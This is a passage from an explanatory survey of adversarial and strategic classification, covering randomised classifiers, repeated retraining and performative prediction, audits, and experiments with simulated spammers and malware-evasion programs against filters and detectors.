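*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) adds randomness to Brückner and colleagues' Nash model. The learner chooses an average and a spread for each weight, and the adversary does the same for each feature of the altered inputs. An equilibrium exists if the sets of possible choices are closed, bounded and convex, the expected costs vary continuously, and neither side's expected cost has separate low regions as that side varies its own choice. Stronger conditions make the equilibrium unique, but Rota Bulò and colleagues warn that enforcing them could make the classifier worse. One way to meet them is to penalise the adversary more for changing inputs, which makes the simulated attacks too weak to train against.

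Rota Bulò and colleagues set each classifier to block 1% of legitimate inputs and tested it against altered spam and malicious PDF files. The randomised version detected more of these attacks than the ordinary Nash version, though it was slightly worse at detecting unaltered malicious PDFs. A worst-case classifier without randomisation was also more robust than the Nash version. The researchers attribute the advantage on spam to more even weights, which force an attacker to change more words, but they leave open how the evenness of the weights relates to randomisation. The tests therefore don't show that randomisation itself helped.

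### Equal odds or no randomness

Vorobeychik and Li reach a simpler conclusion about how much to randomise. Their learner has two trained classifiers that disagree on a share *D* of inputs, and uses the first with probability *p*. In a targeted attack, the adversary designs an input to fool one of them. The attack always succeeds if the learner uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1 − *D* if it uses the other. The adversary targets whichever is in more frequent use, so the success rate is

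1 − *D* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

This is lowest when *p* is one half. The learner should therefore use both classifiers equally often, even if one is much less accurate.

Randomising between two classifiers helps little when both are accurate. Two classifiers that each have an error rate of 2% can disagree on at most 4% of inputs, so choosing between them with equal probability reduces the adversary's success rate only from 100% to 98%, and an adversary who can try again loses little. Worse classifiers would disagree more and offer more protection, but Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using them. They think the result suggests that a model with only targeted attacks is too narrow.

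An indiscriminate attack affects a broad range of inputs. In most versions of the model, the learner facing such an attack should always use the more accurate classifier, because sometimes using the other one adds errors and does little to divert the attack. Vorobeychik and Li place spam closer to this case, and phishing messages written for a particular victim closer to a targeted attack.

Dritsoula and colleagues get graded probabilities because their attacker gives up some reward to look more like an honest user. Vorobeychik and Li's attacker faces no such trade-off, and their learner needs less information because it can measure the error rates and the disagreement on its own data. The learner still has to judge what kind of attack to expect. But their model combines false positives and false negatives into one error rate, so an email provider can't use it to work out whether randomising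 would block more genuine mail.

### Randomised and ambiguous rules for applicants

Randomness can also reduce applicants' incentive to change their features. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies applicants with a single feature, such as a credit score. The learner publishes a distribution over classifiers and draws one after they have responded.

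Suppose a loan is worth 10 to an applicant, and raising a credit score by 20 points costs 3. With a fixed cutoff, someone just below it gains 7 by raising their score. If a randomised rule increases the chance of approval by only 25 percentage points for those 20 points, they are worth 2.5, which is less than they cost, so the applicant leaves the score alone. Braverman and Garg prove that for simple cost functions, the most efficient randomised rule gives nobody a reason to manipulate. But chance then decides some applications, so a bank may refuse a qualified borrower and approve someone with a lower score. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) adds that training a randomised classifier need not take more data than training a fixed one.

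A learner can also create uncertainty by withholding information. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), applicants know several classifiers that the learner might use, but not which one applies. On artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% with one fully disclosed classifier, 94.5% with two possibilities and 99.2% with three. With three possibilities, the classifier in use was the same as one trained without regard to manipulation, which was only 62.9% accurate when applicants knew it. The ambiguous rule also placed a very low burden on applicants.

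How well this works depends on what people believe about the rules. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that can release true but incomplete information about its classifier. The right amount can help qualified applicants pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that this model assumes all applicants start with the same beliefs about which classifier is in use. Real applicants' beliefs may differ widely, for example because only some can pay for advice.

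#### Changing the rule after each applicant

In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao consider a learner that sees applicants one at a time and can change its classifier after each. The learner draws each classifier at random. An adversary chooses the applicant, knowing the probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn. The learner then shows the applicant the drawn classifier, and the applicant responds.

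Revealing the draw helps the learner here, although it would defeat the purpose of randomising in the app store example. Earlier work by Ahmadi and co-authors showed that the learner's avoidable mistakes may remain a constant share of all decisions if it hides the draw, but that this share can shrink towards zero if it reveals it. The randomness protects the learner against an unfavourable sequence of applicants, and it can do this even when the applicants know the draw.

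Suppose one of the candidate classifiers would make no mistakes, even after applicants manipulate their features. Let *T* be the number of applicants, *k* the largest number of manipulations open to any of them, and *d* the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner might have to make if nobody manipulated. Hutton and colleagues give a randomised method whose expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to √(*Td* log *k*). The best known guarantee for a deterministic method is proportional to *dk* log *k*. If *d* is 5, *k* is 100 and *T* is 10,000, these bounds are about 480 and 2,300, ignoring constant factors.

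The advantage disappears in the long run. Hutton and colleagues also prove that once *T* exceeds *dk*², no learner, randomised or not, can guarantee fewer mistakes than a number proportional to *dk*. This was the first such limit for randomised learners.

These guarantees do not require probabilities for the applicants' costs or beliefs, because they cover the worst possible sequence. But they do require knowledge of which manipulations each person could make. Without it, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of candidate classifiers.

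The method also has a drawback for the learner, which must accept whoever applies in some randomly chosen rounds. Nobody has a reason to manipulate in these rounds, so the learner sees the applicant's true features and can rule out every candidate classifier that would have made a mistake. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 applicants, the simplest version has about 260 such rounds.

When no candidate classifier is perfect, a refined method matches the best possible rate for learning without manipulation. This method also accepts everyone in some rounds, and Hutton and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to its candidate classifiers cannot always match that rate. Honest borrowers lose nothing in those rounds, but the bank may lend to people who won't repay. A malware scanner using this method would have to let every file through in those rounds, leaving its users unprotected.

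## Repeated retraining and the order of moves

A learner seldom knows in advance how applicants will respond to a classifier, so it commonly deploys one, collects new data, refits it and repeats. This process can settle on a classifier that still makes avoidable errors. It also changes the order of moves in the game if the learner refits faster than applicants can adjust.

### A cutoff within reach

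*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of applicants. Its example is the number of books in a child's home, which is a good predictor of success at school. If a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread. In the paper's Stackelberg model, the learner moves first and aims to give each applicant the verdict that fits the features they had before paying to change them.

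Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every score. Applicants who start at 60 or above are qualified, meaning they will repay, and the rest will not. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and each will raise theirs by up to 20 points to get the loan.

With a cutoff of 60, everyone who starts at 40 or above gets a loan. This includes the people who start between 40 and 60, who make up 20% of all applicants and won't repay. With a cutoff of 80, only people who start at 60 or above can reach it, so the lender makes no errors.

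Hardt and colleagues prove that a cutoff of this kind is the best rule whenever manipulation costs are "separable". This roughly means that each set of features has its own cost, and moving from one set to another costs only the difference, as a family with 50 books pays only for the next 50. Their algorithm tries each possible cutoff on labelled examples and counts everyone within reach of it as accepted. For the lender, it would choose 80. The algorithm requires the manipulation cost and examples from before anyone manipulated. For general costs, even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard.

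The higher cutoff burdens qualified people who start between 60 and 80, because they must now raise their scores to get a loan they would have repaid anyway.

| Cutoff | Applicants wrongly accepted | Qualified people who must raise their score | Average rise per qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 0% | 0 points |
| 70 | 10% | 25% | 1.25 points |
| 80 | 0% | 50% | 5 points |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to qualified people the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in accuracy over the ordinary cutoff increases this burden. The Stackelberg cutoff, 80 in this example, gives the highest accuracy but also the highest burden of any cutoff worth considering. The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap between groups widens as accuracy improves. They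 therefore recommend that institutions consider cutoffs between the ordinary one and the Stackelberg one.

### Why retraining stops at 70

A lender who doesn't know how much applicants will raise their scores might start with a cutoff of 60 and retrain. The applicants who started between 40 and 60 all now score exactly 60, and none of them repays, while everyone above 60 does. The best fit to these data is a cutoff just above 60, which excludes the applicants at 60 and almost nobody else. Applicants then move up to the new cutoff, and the lender raises it again.

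At a cutoff *c* between 60 and 80, the crowd consists of everyone who started between *c* − 20 and *c*. Unqualified people in the crowd make up (80 − *c*)% of all applicants, and qualified people make up (*c* − 60)%. At a cutoff of 62, these shares are 18% and 2%, so the lender gains by excluding the crowd. At 70, both shares are 10%, so raising the cutoff would replace wrongly accepting 10% of applicants with wrongly rejecting another 10%. If the lender keeps its cutoff when two options are tied, retraining stops there.

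The outcome depends on how the lender breaks ties between cutoffs. When the cutoff is 70, nobody has a visible score between 50 and 70, so every cutoff in that gap fits the data equally well. A lender who chose the middle of the gap would go back to 60 and start again.

The lender never tries a cutoff of 80 because it looks bad in the data from applicants who responded to a cutoff of 70. In those data, a cutoff of 80 would wrongly reject 20% of all applicants. These are the qualified half of the crowd at 70 and the people who started between 70 and 80. In reality, they would all move up to 80 if the lender used that cutoff.

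### Stable points and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this problem. A prediction is performative if it influences the data it is meant to predict. One example is manipulation by applicants. Another is when a bank predicts that people will default and charges them more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

Let θ be the numbers that define a model, *D*(θ) the distribution of data after the learner deploys it, and ℓ(*z*; θ) its loss on an example *z*. Repeated retraining chooses

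θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *D*(θₜ).

A stable point θₛ is a model that this step leaves unchanged, because it has the lowest loss on the data that result from deploying it, *D*(θₛ). An optimal point minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *D*(θ), which changes with θ. In strategic classification, the optimal point is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the learner as leader.

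With the lender's rule for ties, every cutoff from 70 to 80 is stable, and 80 is also optimal. A lender who starts at 60 and raises the cutoff stops at 70, the stable cutoff with the most errors. Starting too high, at 90 for example, does not help. Qualified people who started between 60 and 70 can't reach that cutoff, so they keep their original scores. The lender sees that they were worth accepting, drops the cutoff to 60, and raises it to 70 again.

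An optimal point need not be stable either. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, one group of borrowers repays with a probability of 70%, plus a tenth of the amount by which the lender's prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of about 72.2% is stable because it matches the resulting repayment rate. The optimal prediction is 75%, which has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2000 compared with 0.2006) because the higher prediction makes repayment more certain. But only 72.5% of borrowers then repay, so a learner who retrained would lower its prediction.

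Stable points are also easier to verify than optimal ones. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a learner can check that a model is stable using only the data produced by deploying it. But to confirm that a model is optimal, the learner has to know how people would respond to every alternative.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

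ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move per unit change in the model. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes per unit change in the data or the model. The strong convexity γ is the loss's minimum curvature with respect to the model. Retraining therefore settles if people respond weakly to a change of model compared with how firmly the data determine the best fit.

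The proof shows that refitting multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance from the stable point at least halves with each refit, and after ten rounds it is less than 0.1% of what it was. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may not converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the learner predicts at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

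The theorem does not cover the lender. The data change gradually with the cutoff, but the number of errors is neither smooth nor convex.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated lending with records of 18,357 people. Applicants could alter three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines, and responded like Brückner and Scheffer's adversary with a linear loss. ε was larger when features were easier to manipulate. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to converge when ε was large. The convergence guarantee applied only to ε = 0.01, so its condition is probably stricter than necessary in this case.

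#### How good the stable point is

If the loss changes by at most *L* per unit change in the data, every stable point is within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal point, so the two are close when ε is small. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable point is the model with the highest loss after people respond, once ε exceeds half the limit, γ/(2β). Retraining still converges to that model, and the gap between its loss and the lowest achievable loss can be arbitrarily large. A learner therefore can't infer that a model is good from the fact that retraining has stopped changing it.

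#### Ordinary drift and strong responses

Real data usually also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds this ordinary drift to the model and finds that it loosens the condition to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share of the data's distribution, in any round, that does not depend on the model. If that share is one half, people can respond twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. However, the stable point now moves over time, so retraining keeps following it and never finishes. Large drift can move it a long way between rounds.

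A suitable penalty can also make retraining converge when people respond strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. If watch time equals a video's quality plus three times the prediction, each round of ordinary retraining triples the distance from the stable point. If the platform penalises large predictions heavily enough to divide each round's refitted predictions by seven, the distance falls to three-sevenths of its previous value each round. The predictions settle at a quarter of the videos' quality, so they rank the videos correctly despite being on the wrong scale.

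This requires that part of the outcome is independent of the model and that the prediction affects the rest in a simple way. The lender's problem does not meet these conditions, because the repayment rate at a given score depends on who has moved to that score.

### Mixtures of models

When people respond too strongly, a stable model may not exist, or the learner may be unable to find one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding one can be PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is above 1, even with a smooth and strongly convex loss. Problems in the class PPAD, such as computing a Nash equilibrium, always have a solution, but no one knows an efficient method that works in every case.

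Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both difficulties by letting the learner randomise. Their result needs no assumption about how people respond. The learner deploys models θ₁ to θ_T one after another, sees an example *z*ₜ after each, and updates the model with a "no-regret" algorithm. Regret is the difference between the total loss of the models used and that of the best single model in hindsight:

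Regret(*T*) = Σ ℓ(*z*ₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(*z*ₜ; θ).

With a no-regret algorithm, Regret(*T*)/*T* approaches zero as *T* grows. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, is one such algorithm for convex losses. The learner then keeps all *T* models and picks one at random each time.

If the average regret is 0.01, no single model would have had an average loss more than 0.01 lower on the same data. This is the definition of the mixture being stable to within 0.01, apart from chance variation in the examples, which Farina and Perdomo show averages out. In the example where ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1, the learner can mix a prediction of ½ with one just below it. Both outcomes then occur equally often, and no fixed prediction does noticeably better on the resulting data.

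Even without assumptions about how people respond, a stable solution may not be optimal. A lender who always uses a cutoff of 70 has no regret, because no other cutoff does better on the data collected at 70. This "mixture" of one cutoff is therefore stable, but it wrongly accepts 10% of applicants. People must also respond to the particular model the learner draws, so this setting differs from one in which the learner hides the draw to keep them guessing.

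The first method can require very many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen new models a year. Their second method needs roughly *d* ln(1/*a*) deployments to find a mixture that is stable to within *a*, where *d* is the number of model parameters. For ten parameters and *a* = 0.01, this is about 46, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A method whose average regret shrinks like 1/√*T* after *T* deployments would need about 10,000. They also prove that no method can do much better than theirs in the worst case when *a* is small.

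If εβ/γ is at most 1, the learner doesn't need to keep randomising, because averaging the parameters of the models in the second method's mixture gives a single stable model. The newer method therefore gives the same kind of answer as the older theory when people's responses are weak enough for that theory to apply.

### When rejected people's outcomes are missing

All these results assume that the learner eventually sees everyone's outcome, but a lender does not find out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on accepted people can end arbitrarily far from the stable point, even if nobody responds to the model.

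In one example, everyone would repay a loan. The model has a single weight, which raises the score of 10% of people and lowers the score of the other 90% by the same amount. With complete data, the best weight is zero. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, it accepts only the 10%. They all repay, so the lender increases the weight as far as it can, and the predictions for the other 90% get worse.

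The lender with a cutoff of 90 has a similar problem. It accepts everyone who started at 70 or above, and they all repay. It would lower the cutoff if it knew that people between 60 and 70 also repay, but it doesn't see their outcomes, so it keeps wrongly rejecting 10% of applicants. The online learning methods of Hutton, Melrod and Shao avoid this problem by accepting everyone in some rounds.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead use the features of rejected people and a range for the probability that each would have repaid. The learner uses actual outcomes for accepted people and, for rejected people, a pessimistic estimate of the loss based on this range. The retrained models then stay within a limited distance of the stable point that complete data would give, although they may not settle on one model. The limit is tighter when the learner rejects fewer people or has more information about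 whether they would have repaid. With no such information, the range is 0 to 1 and the guarantee is weak. In simulated lending with a fairness penalty, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome.

### How update speed decides who leads

The discussion so far assumes that applicants have time to respond fully before each refit. The learner therefore moves first in every round, but it doesn't use this advantage because it fits each model to the previous round's data. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the learner chooses how often to update.

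A learner who updates slowly can act as the leader. It deploys slightly different models, waits for people to respond to each, and moves towards those with lower losses. The lender with a cutoff of 70 could try 72 for a while. Wrong acceptances would fall from 10% to 8%, so the lender would keep raising the cutoff. It would stop at 80, since a cutoff of 82 would wrongly reject the 2% of people who started between 60 and 62. Zrnic and colleagues prove that this kind of search approaches the learner's Stackelberg equilibrium if the learner's loss, after people respond, is a convex function of the model.

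A learner who updates much faster than its opponents becomes the follower. Suppose an email provider retrains its filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. For most of the week, the filter has already adapted to the latest spam. A sensible spammer therefore chooses messages that will do well against the retrained filter, as a Stackelberg leader would. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would raise fares, then logged back on.

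#### Why both sides can prefer a fast learner

In a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first, because the follower sees the leader's move before choosing its own. Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum, so Zrnic and colleagues analyze two common cases. The first is linear regression, in which the learner predicts a number.

Suppose a person's outcome equals a single feature plus noise, and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The learner predicts *w* times the feature. People want high predictions, and each person can shift their feature by up to 3 without changing the outcome.

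If the learner moves first, people shift by the full 3 whenever *w* is positive. The learner foresees this and chooses *w* = 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1. If people move first with a shift of *s*, the learner's best fit is *w* = 1/(1 + *s*²), and the predictions for them rise by *s*/(1 + *s*²). This rise is largest when *s* is 1, so they shift by 1 instead of 3.

| | Learner leads | Applicants lead |
|---|---|---|
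| Shift in the feature | 3 | 1 |
| Weight *w* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rise in predictions | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Learner's loss above the noise | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better when applicants lead. If applicants could shift by at most 1, the order would make no difference. The example also depends on the learner having no intercept, since an intercept would let it subtract a shift that everyone makes.

The second case is logistic regression, where only unqualified people manipulate. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when applicants lead. In some of their simulations both sides did better, mainly when unqualified people were common and could shift their features far. When 90% of people were qualified, or when the largest possible shift was small, the two orders led to the same result.

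#### What the result requires

Zrnic and colleagues assume that manipulation never changes whether someone is qualified and, in the logistic case, that there is a fixed limit on how far people can manipulate. The learner must be able to judge how quickly people adapt, and must itself adapt at a very different speed. The applicants must also learn from experience well enough to have no regret in the long run. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that this no-regret assumption is hard to apply to individual applicants, because the changes open to each person differ and the number of possible changes can be enormous or infinite.

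The model also treats all applicants as making one collective choice. A single spammer among thousands who holds back loses sales and has little effect on the next filter. Restraint is more plausible for a group that can coordinate, like the drivers.

Moving second is not always better for the learner, either. The lender can avoid all errors by committing to a cutoff of 80, so it would gain nothing by moving second. Whether real applicants anticipate an institution's next update is a separate, empirical question.

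### When manipulation makes a problem unlearnable

Slow updates and careful searches rely on the learner being able to find a good classifier from a finite amount of data. Manipulation can make this impossible. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty of learning by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. A set is learnable from a finite number of examples only if its VC dimension is finite.

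A set of classifiers with a VC dimension of 1 is among the easiest to learn, but one such set produces a problem with an infinite VC dimension when each person can move a short distance along a line.

A small version of the construction shows why. Each group of whole numbers chosen from 1, 2 and 3 has its own classifier, which accepts a single point just above each number in the group. The offset is slightly different for each group. The classifier for 1 and 3, for example, accepts only 1.101 and 3.101. No two classifiers accept the same point, so the set of classifiers can't label even two points in all four ways.

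If people can move by up to a third, someone at 1.333 can reach 1.101 and someone at 3.333 can reach 3.101, but someone at 2.333 can reach neither. The classifier therefore accepts the first and third people and rejects the second. The other groups give the other patterns, so the eight classifiers can now label these three people in all eight ways. The same construction works for any number of people. Before manipulation, the tiny offsets meant that no two classifiers accepted the same point, but the offsets no longer matter once people can move a little.

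Real classifiers rarely look like this. Filmus and colleagues prove that the problem remains learnable if formulas using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the classifiers and the possible moves. This covers linear classifiers, many decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions. Manipulation may still increase the amount of data needed, and the most general version of the theorem does not quantify the increase. Manipulation can also make learning easier. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm for separable costs is efficient even when the qualified group is computationally hard to learn without manipulation.

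### Audits

In the models above, the learner can respond to manipulation only by changing the classifier. Lenders can also check whether applicants' claims are true. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the learner choose both a classifier and an audit policy, which sets how often the learner detects a false claim about each feature and how severe the penalty is.

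In the example, an applicant needs one more point to get a loan. The loan is worth 1, a rejection is worth 0, and being caught faking is worth −1. Being caught is therefore 2 worse than succeeding, so a 5% chance of detection lowers the expected payoff of faking by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

| Way to gain the point | Cost of the change | Price with 5% detection | Price with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
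| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Increase real income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake an asset report | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fake an income figure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The applicant fakes the asset report when the detection rate is 5% but earns the credential when it is 40%, although the classifier and the cost of each change are the same. Faking stops being the better choice at 20% detection, where its expected cost reaches 0.6. A model that includes only the costs of changing features can't explain why people with identical costs cheat in one setting and improve in another.

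Audits can also ease the conflict between accuracy and social burden. In the cutoff example, suppose every rise in score is fake and the expected penalty is at least as large as the value of a loan. Then nobody manipulates their score, so the lender can use a cutoff of 60 without errors, and qualified people don't have to raise their scores to get a loan. More generally, with audits a learner can keep a feature that predicts well but is easy to fake, instead of giving it little weight or dropping it.

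Auditing works best if audits are cheap and never accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that checks cost money and, in their welfare analysis, that some checks flag honest applicants by mistake. Total welfare is then highest when audits are just strict enough to deter faking, because stricter audits only add costs and false accusations. Applicants care only about the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught, so a learner can deter them equally well with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe ones. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more frequent checks. The learner must also be able to impose the penalty, which is much harder with a spammer who can open a new account than with a loan applicant who has to prove their identity.

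## Experiments with simulated adversaries

Researchers can't recruit real spammers and malware authors for experiments, so they often write a program that simulates the adversary, run it against a classifier and count the errors. They change only the attack or the defence between runs, so they can tell what caused any difference. However, the same people usually program both sides, so a defence may do well only because it was built to stop the attacker used in the test.

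### The 2004 spam test

Dalvi and colleagues tested their game-based filter on two collections of email. Ling-Spam has 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The other has 642 genuine messages and 789 spam messages. They compared the filter with ordinary naive Bayes, using ten-fold cross-validation.

The simulated spammer gained 20 from each spam message that got through and nothing from a blocked one. Dalvi and colleagues gave it three ways to disguise a message and tested each separately:

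- It could add words at a cost of 1 each, which made up to 20 words affordable.
- It could add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, which made up to 200 characters affordable.
- It could replace words with synonyms from a dictionary database at a cost of 1 each.

The learner gained 1 from each correct verdict and lost 1 for each missed spam message. The penalty for blocking a genuine message was 10, 100 or 1,000. With a penalty of 10, the results on Ling-Spam were:

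| Attack | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter | Genuine messages blocked (naive Bayes / adversary-aware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 2 / – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

The spammer got all 481 spam messages past naive Bayes by adding words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, one fewer than naive Bayes had missed before the attack. It could detect the altered messages because it ran the same algorithm as the spammer to predict which words the spammer would add. Most of the 93 were probably messages that naive Bayes would have delivered without added words, so the spammer had no reason to alter them.

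The spammer had fewer options when replacing words with synonyms, because most words have only a few. Naive Bayes still caught 73 spam messages under this attack. But the adversary-aware filter did worse than it had against added words, missing about a third of the spam.

Dalvi and colleagues mainly report average utility per message, which is very sensitive to false positives when the penalty for them is high. With a penalty of 1,000, the error counts for the added-words attack give an average utility of 0.32 for naive Bayes and 0.89 for the adversary-aware filter. About three-fifths of that gap comes from a single genuine message that naive Bayes blocked. The reduction in missed spam at this penalty, from 481 messages to 164, is more reliable.

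In all of these tests, the spammer had the costs and utilities that the learner assumed and used the disguise that it predicted. Dalvi and colleagues did not, for example, test a filter prepared for added words against a spammer who used synonyms. The results therefore show how much a learner can gain from a correct model of the adversary, but not what happens when the model is wrong.

In another test, which imitated ordinary drift, Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on Ling-Spam and used them on the other collection, ignoring the difference in how common spam was. The results were only marginally worse than after training on the second collection. The test may have been mild, because the genuine mail in the second collection was about conferences and jobs, which are also common subjects on an academic mailing list.

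### Why the repeated rounds never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also had the spammer and the learner take repeated turns on Ling-Spam, with the spammer only able to add words. They had worked out the best disguise only against naive Bayes, which the learner no longer used after the first round. As a simplification, the spammer therefore trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications after each round and chose its next disguises to fool that model. The learner used the same model to predict those disguises.

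The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never converged, and the learner's utility alternated between two values.

This happened because the spammer alternated between two sets of words. Suppose "syntax" and "phoneme" are the strongest signs of genuine mail, followed by "lecture" and "workshop". The spammer first adds "syntax" and "phoneme" to its messages. The next model is trained on a lot of spam containing those words and no longer counts them as signs of genuine mail, so the spammer switches to "lecture" and "workshop". Now "syntax" and "phoneme" are rare in spam again, so the following model counts them as signs of genuine mail, and the spammer goes back to them.

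Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, cites the 2004 paper for the view that classification against adversaries is a game with "no fixed equilibrium", but the experiment does not show this. To test whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, each side has to look for its best response to the other's actual strategy. The simulated spammer never did so, because it always modelled the filter as naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues defend this simplification by pointing out that the naive Bayes copy performed about as well as the real filter. But two filters can miss the same number of messages without missing the same ones, so the best disguise against the copy may not be the best against the real filter.

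Even if both sides played exact best responses, alternation would not rule out an equilibrium. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* calls the 2004 procedure "forward myopic", and each side does respond only to the other's last move. Balcan and colleagues proved for linear classifiers that players who do this can keep switching forever in a game where every equilibrium has the same classifier. The words in the spam experiment behave much like the weak features in their proof, which change sign in each round.

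A narrower version of Li's claim may be true. Balcan and colleagues cite a proof by Pinot and co-authors that a similar game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises and the adversary attacks only when doing so changes the verdict. The spammer in the 2004 paper also disguises a message only if that would get it through. The spam game may therefore have no equilibrium in fixed strategies but have one in mixed strategies, like the app store example based on the model of Dritsoula and colleagues. The 2004 paper does not settle when repeated rounds would converge to an equilibrium.

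### When the learner misjudges the adversary

The 2004 tests left out the case where the learner's model of the spammer is wrong. Naveiro and colleagues tested part of this case when they compared adversarial risk analysis with the game solution. Their simulated spammer could add one word to each message. Of their 4,601 emails, 1,813 were spam, and the filters used the presence or absence of 54 words. They split the data at random 100 times, each time training on three-quarters and testing on the rest.

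The first experiment simulated a spammer who matched the learner's assumptions on average. Under this attack, ordinary naive Bayes fell to 76% accuracy and missed half the spam. The risk-analysis filter was 92% accurate and missed 18% of the spam.

Naveiro and colleagues then made the learner wrong only about the spammer's estimate of the chance that the filter would block a given message. In the first experiment, the spammer's actual estimates came from the same family of distributions that the risk-analysis filter assumed. They recognised that this might favour their method, so they ran a second experiment in which they added an error drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

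In both experiments, the risk-analysis filter did better than the game solution when the spammer's estimates were far from the assumed values. When they were close, it matched the game solution if it assumed little uncertainty and did worse if it assumed a lot, because it allowed for errors that the spammer did not make. Its accuracy stayed above 89% in the first experiment and above 87% in the second.

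This is evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps, but the learner's mistake was limited. The spammer's errors were centred on the value the learner expected, and the learner was right about the spammer's gains, its costs and the one-word limit. A spammer who switched to a different kind of disguise would depart much further from the model.

Naveiro and colleagues also tested attacks that added up to two words to each spam message, on three collections, again using the kind of attack that the filter was designed for. On Ling-Spam, two words were enough to get all the spam past naive Bayes, whereas the 2004 spammer could add 20. The risk-analysis filter missed 6% of the spam. On a collection of email from the company Enron, naive Bayes again missed all the spam, while the risk-analysis filter missed 31% and blocked 13% of the genuine mail. How well the defence works therefore depends heavily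 on the data, even when the attacker behaves as expected.

### Repeated retraining against a malware attack

Many defences are trained on the output of an attack program, without modelling the adversary's costs. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, studied how often a malware detector needs such training. Their attack program alters a malicious file without changing what the file does, and learns from the detector's responses which kinds of alteration work. They trained separate detectors for each of three families of Windows malware, using 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples per family.

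They compared three detectors. The first trained only on unaltered files. The second trained once more after the attack program had found altered files that fooled the first. For the third, the attack program and the detector took turns until the program found no new ways through. The researchers then ran the attack program against each detector on files they had held out, with these results:

| Malware family | Evasion, ordinary detector | Evasion, retrained once | Evasion, retrained repeatedly |
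|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

Retraining once nearly solved the problem for Mokes but hardly helped for DCRat. For DCRat, the attack program found 155 successful alterations in each of the first three rounds and then none, so each of the first two retrainings had apparently blocked the known alterations but left as many others open. For Strab, the program found 128, 118, 25, 99 and finally 1 new successful alteration in successive rounds. None of the repeatedly retrained detectors became less accurate on unaltered files, and for Strab accuracy rose from 90% to 98%.

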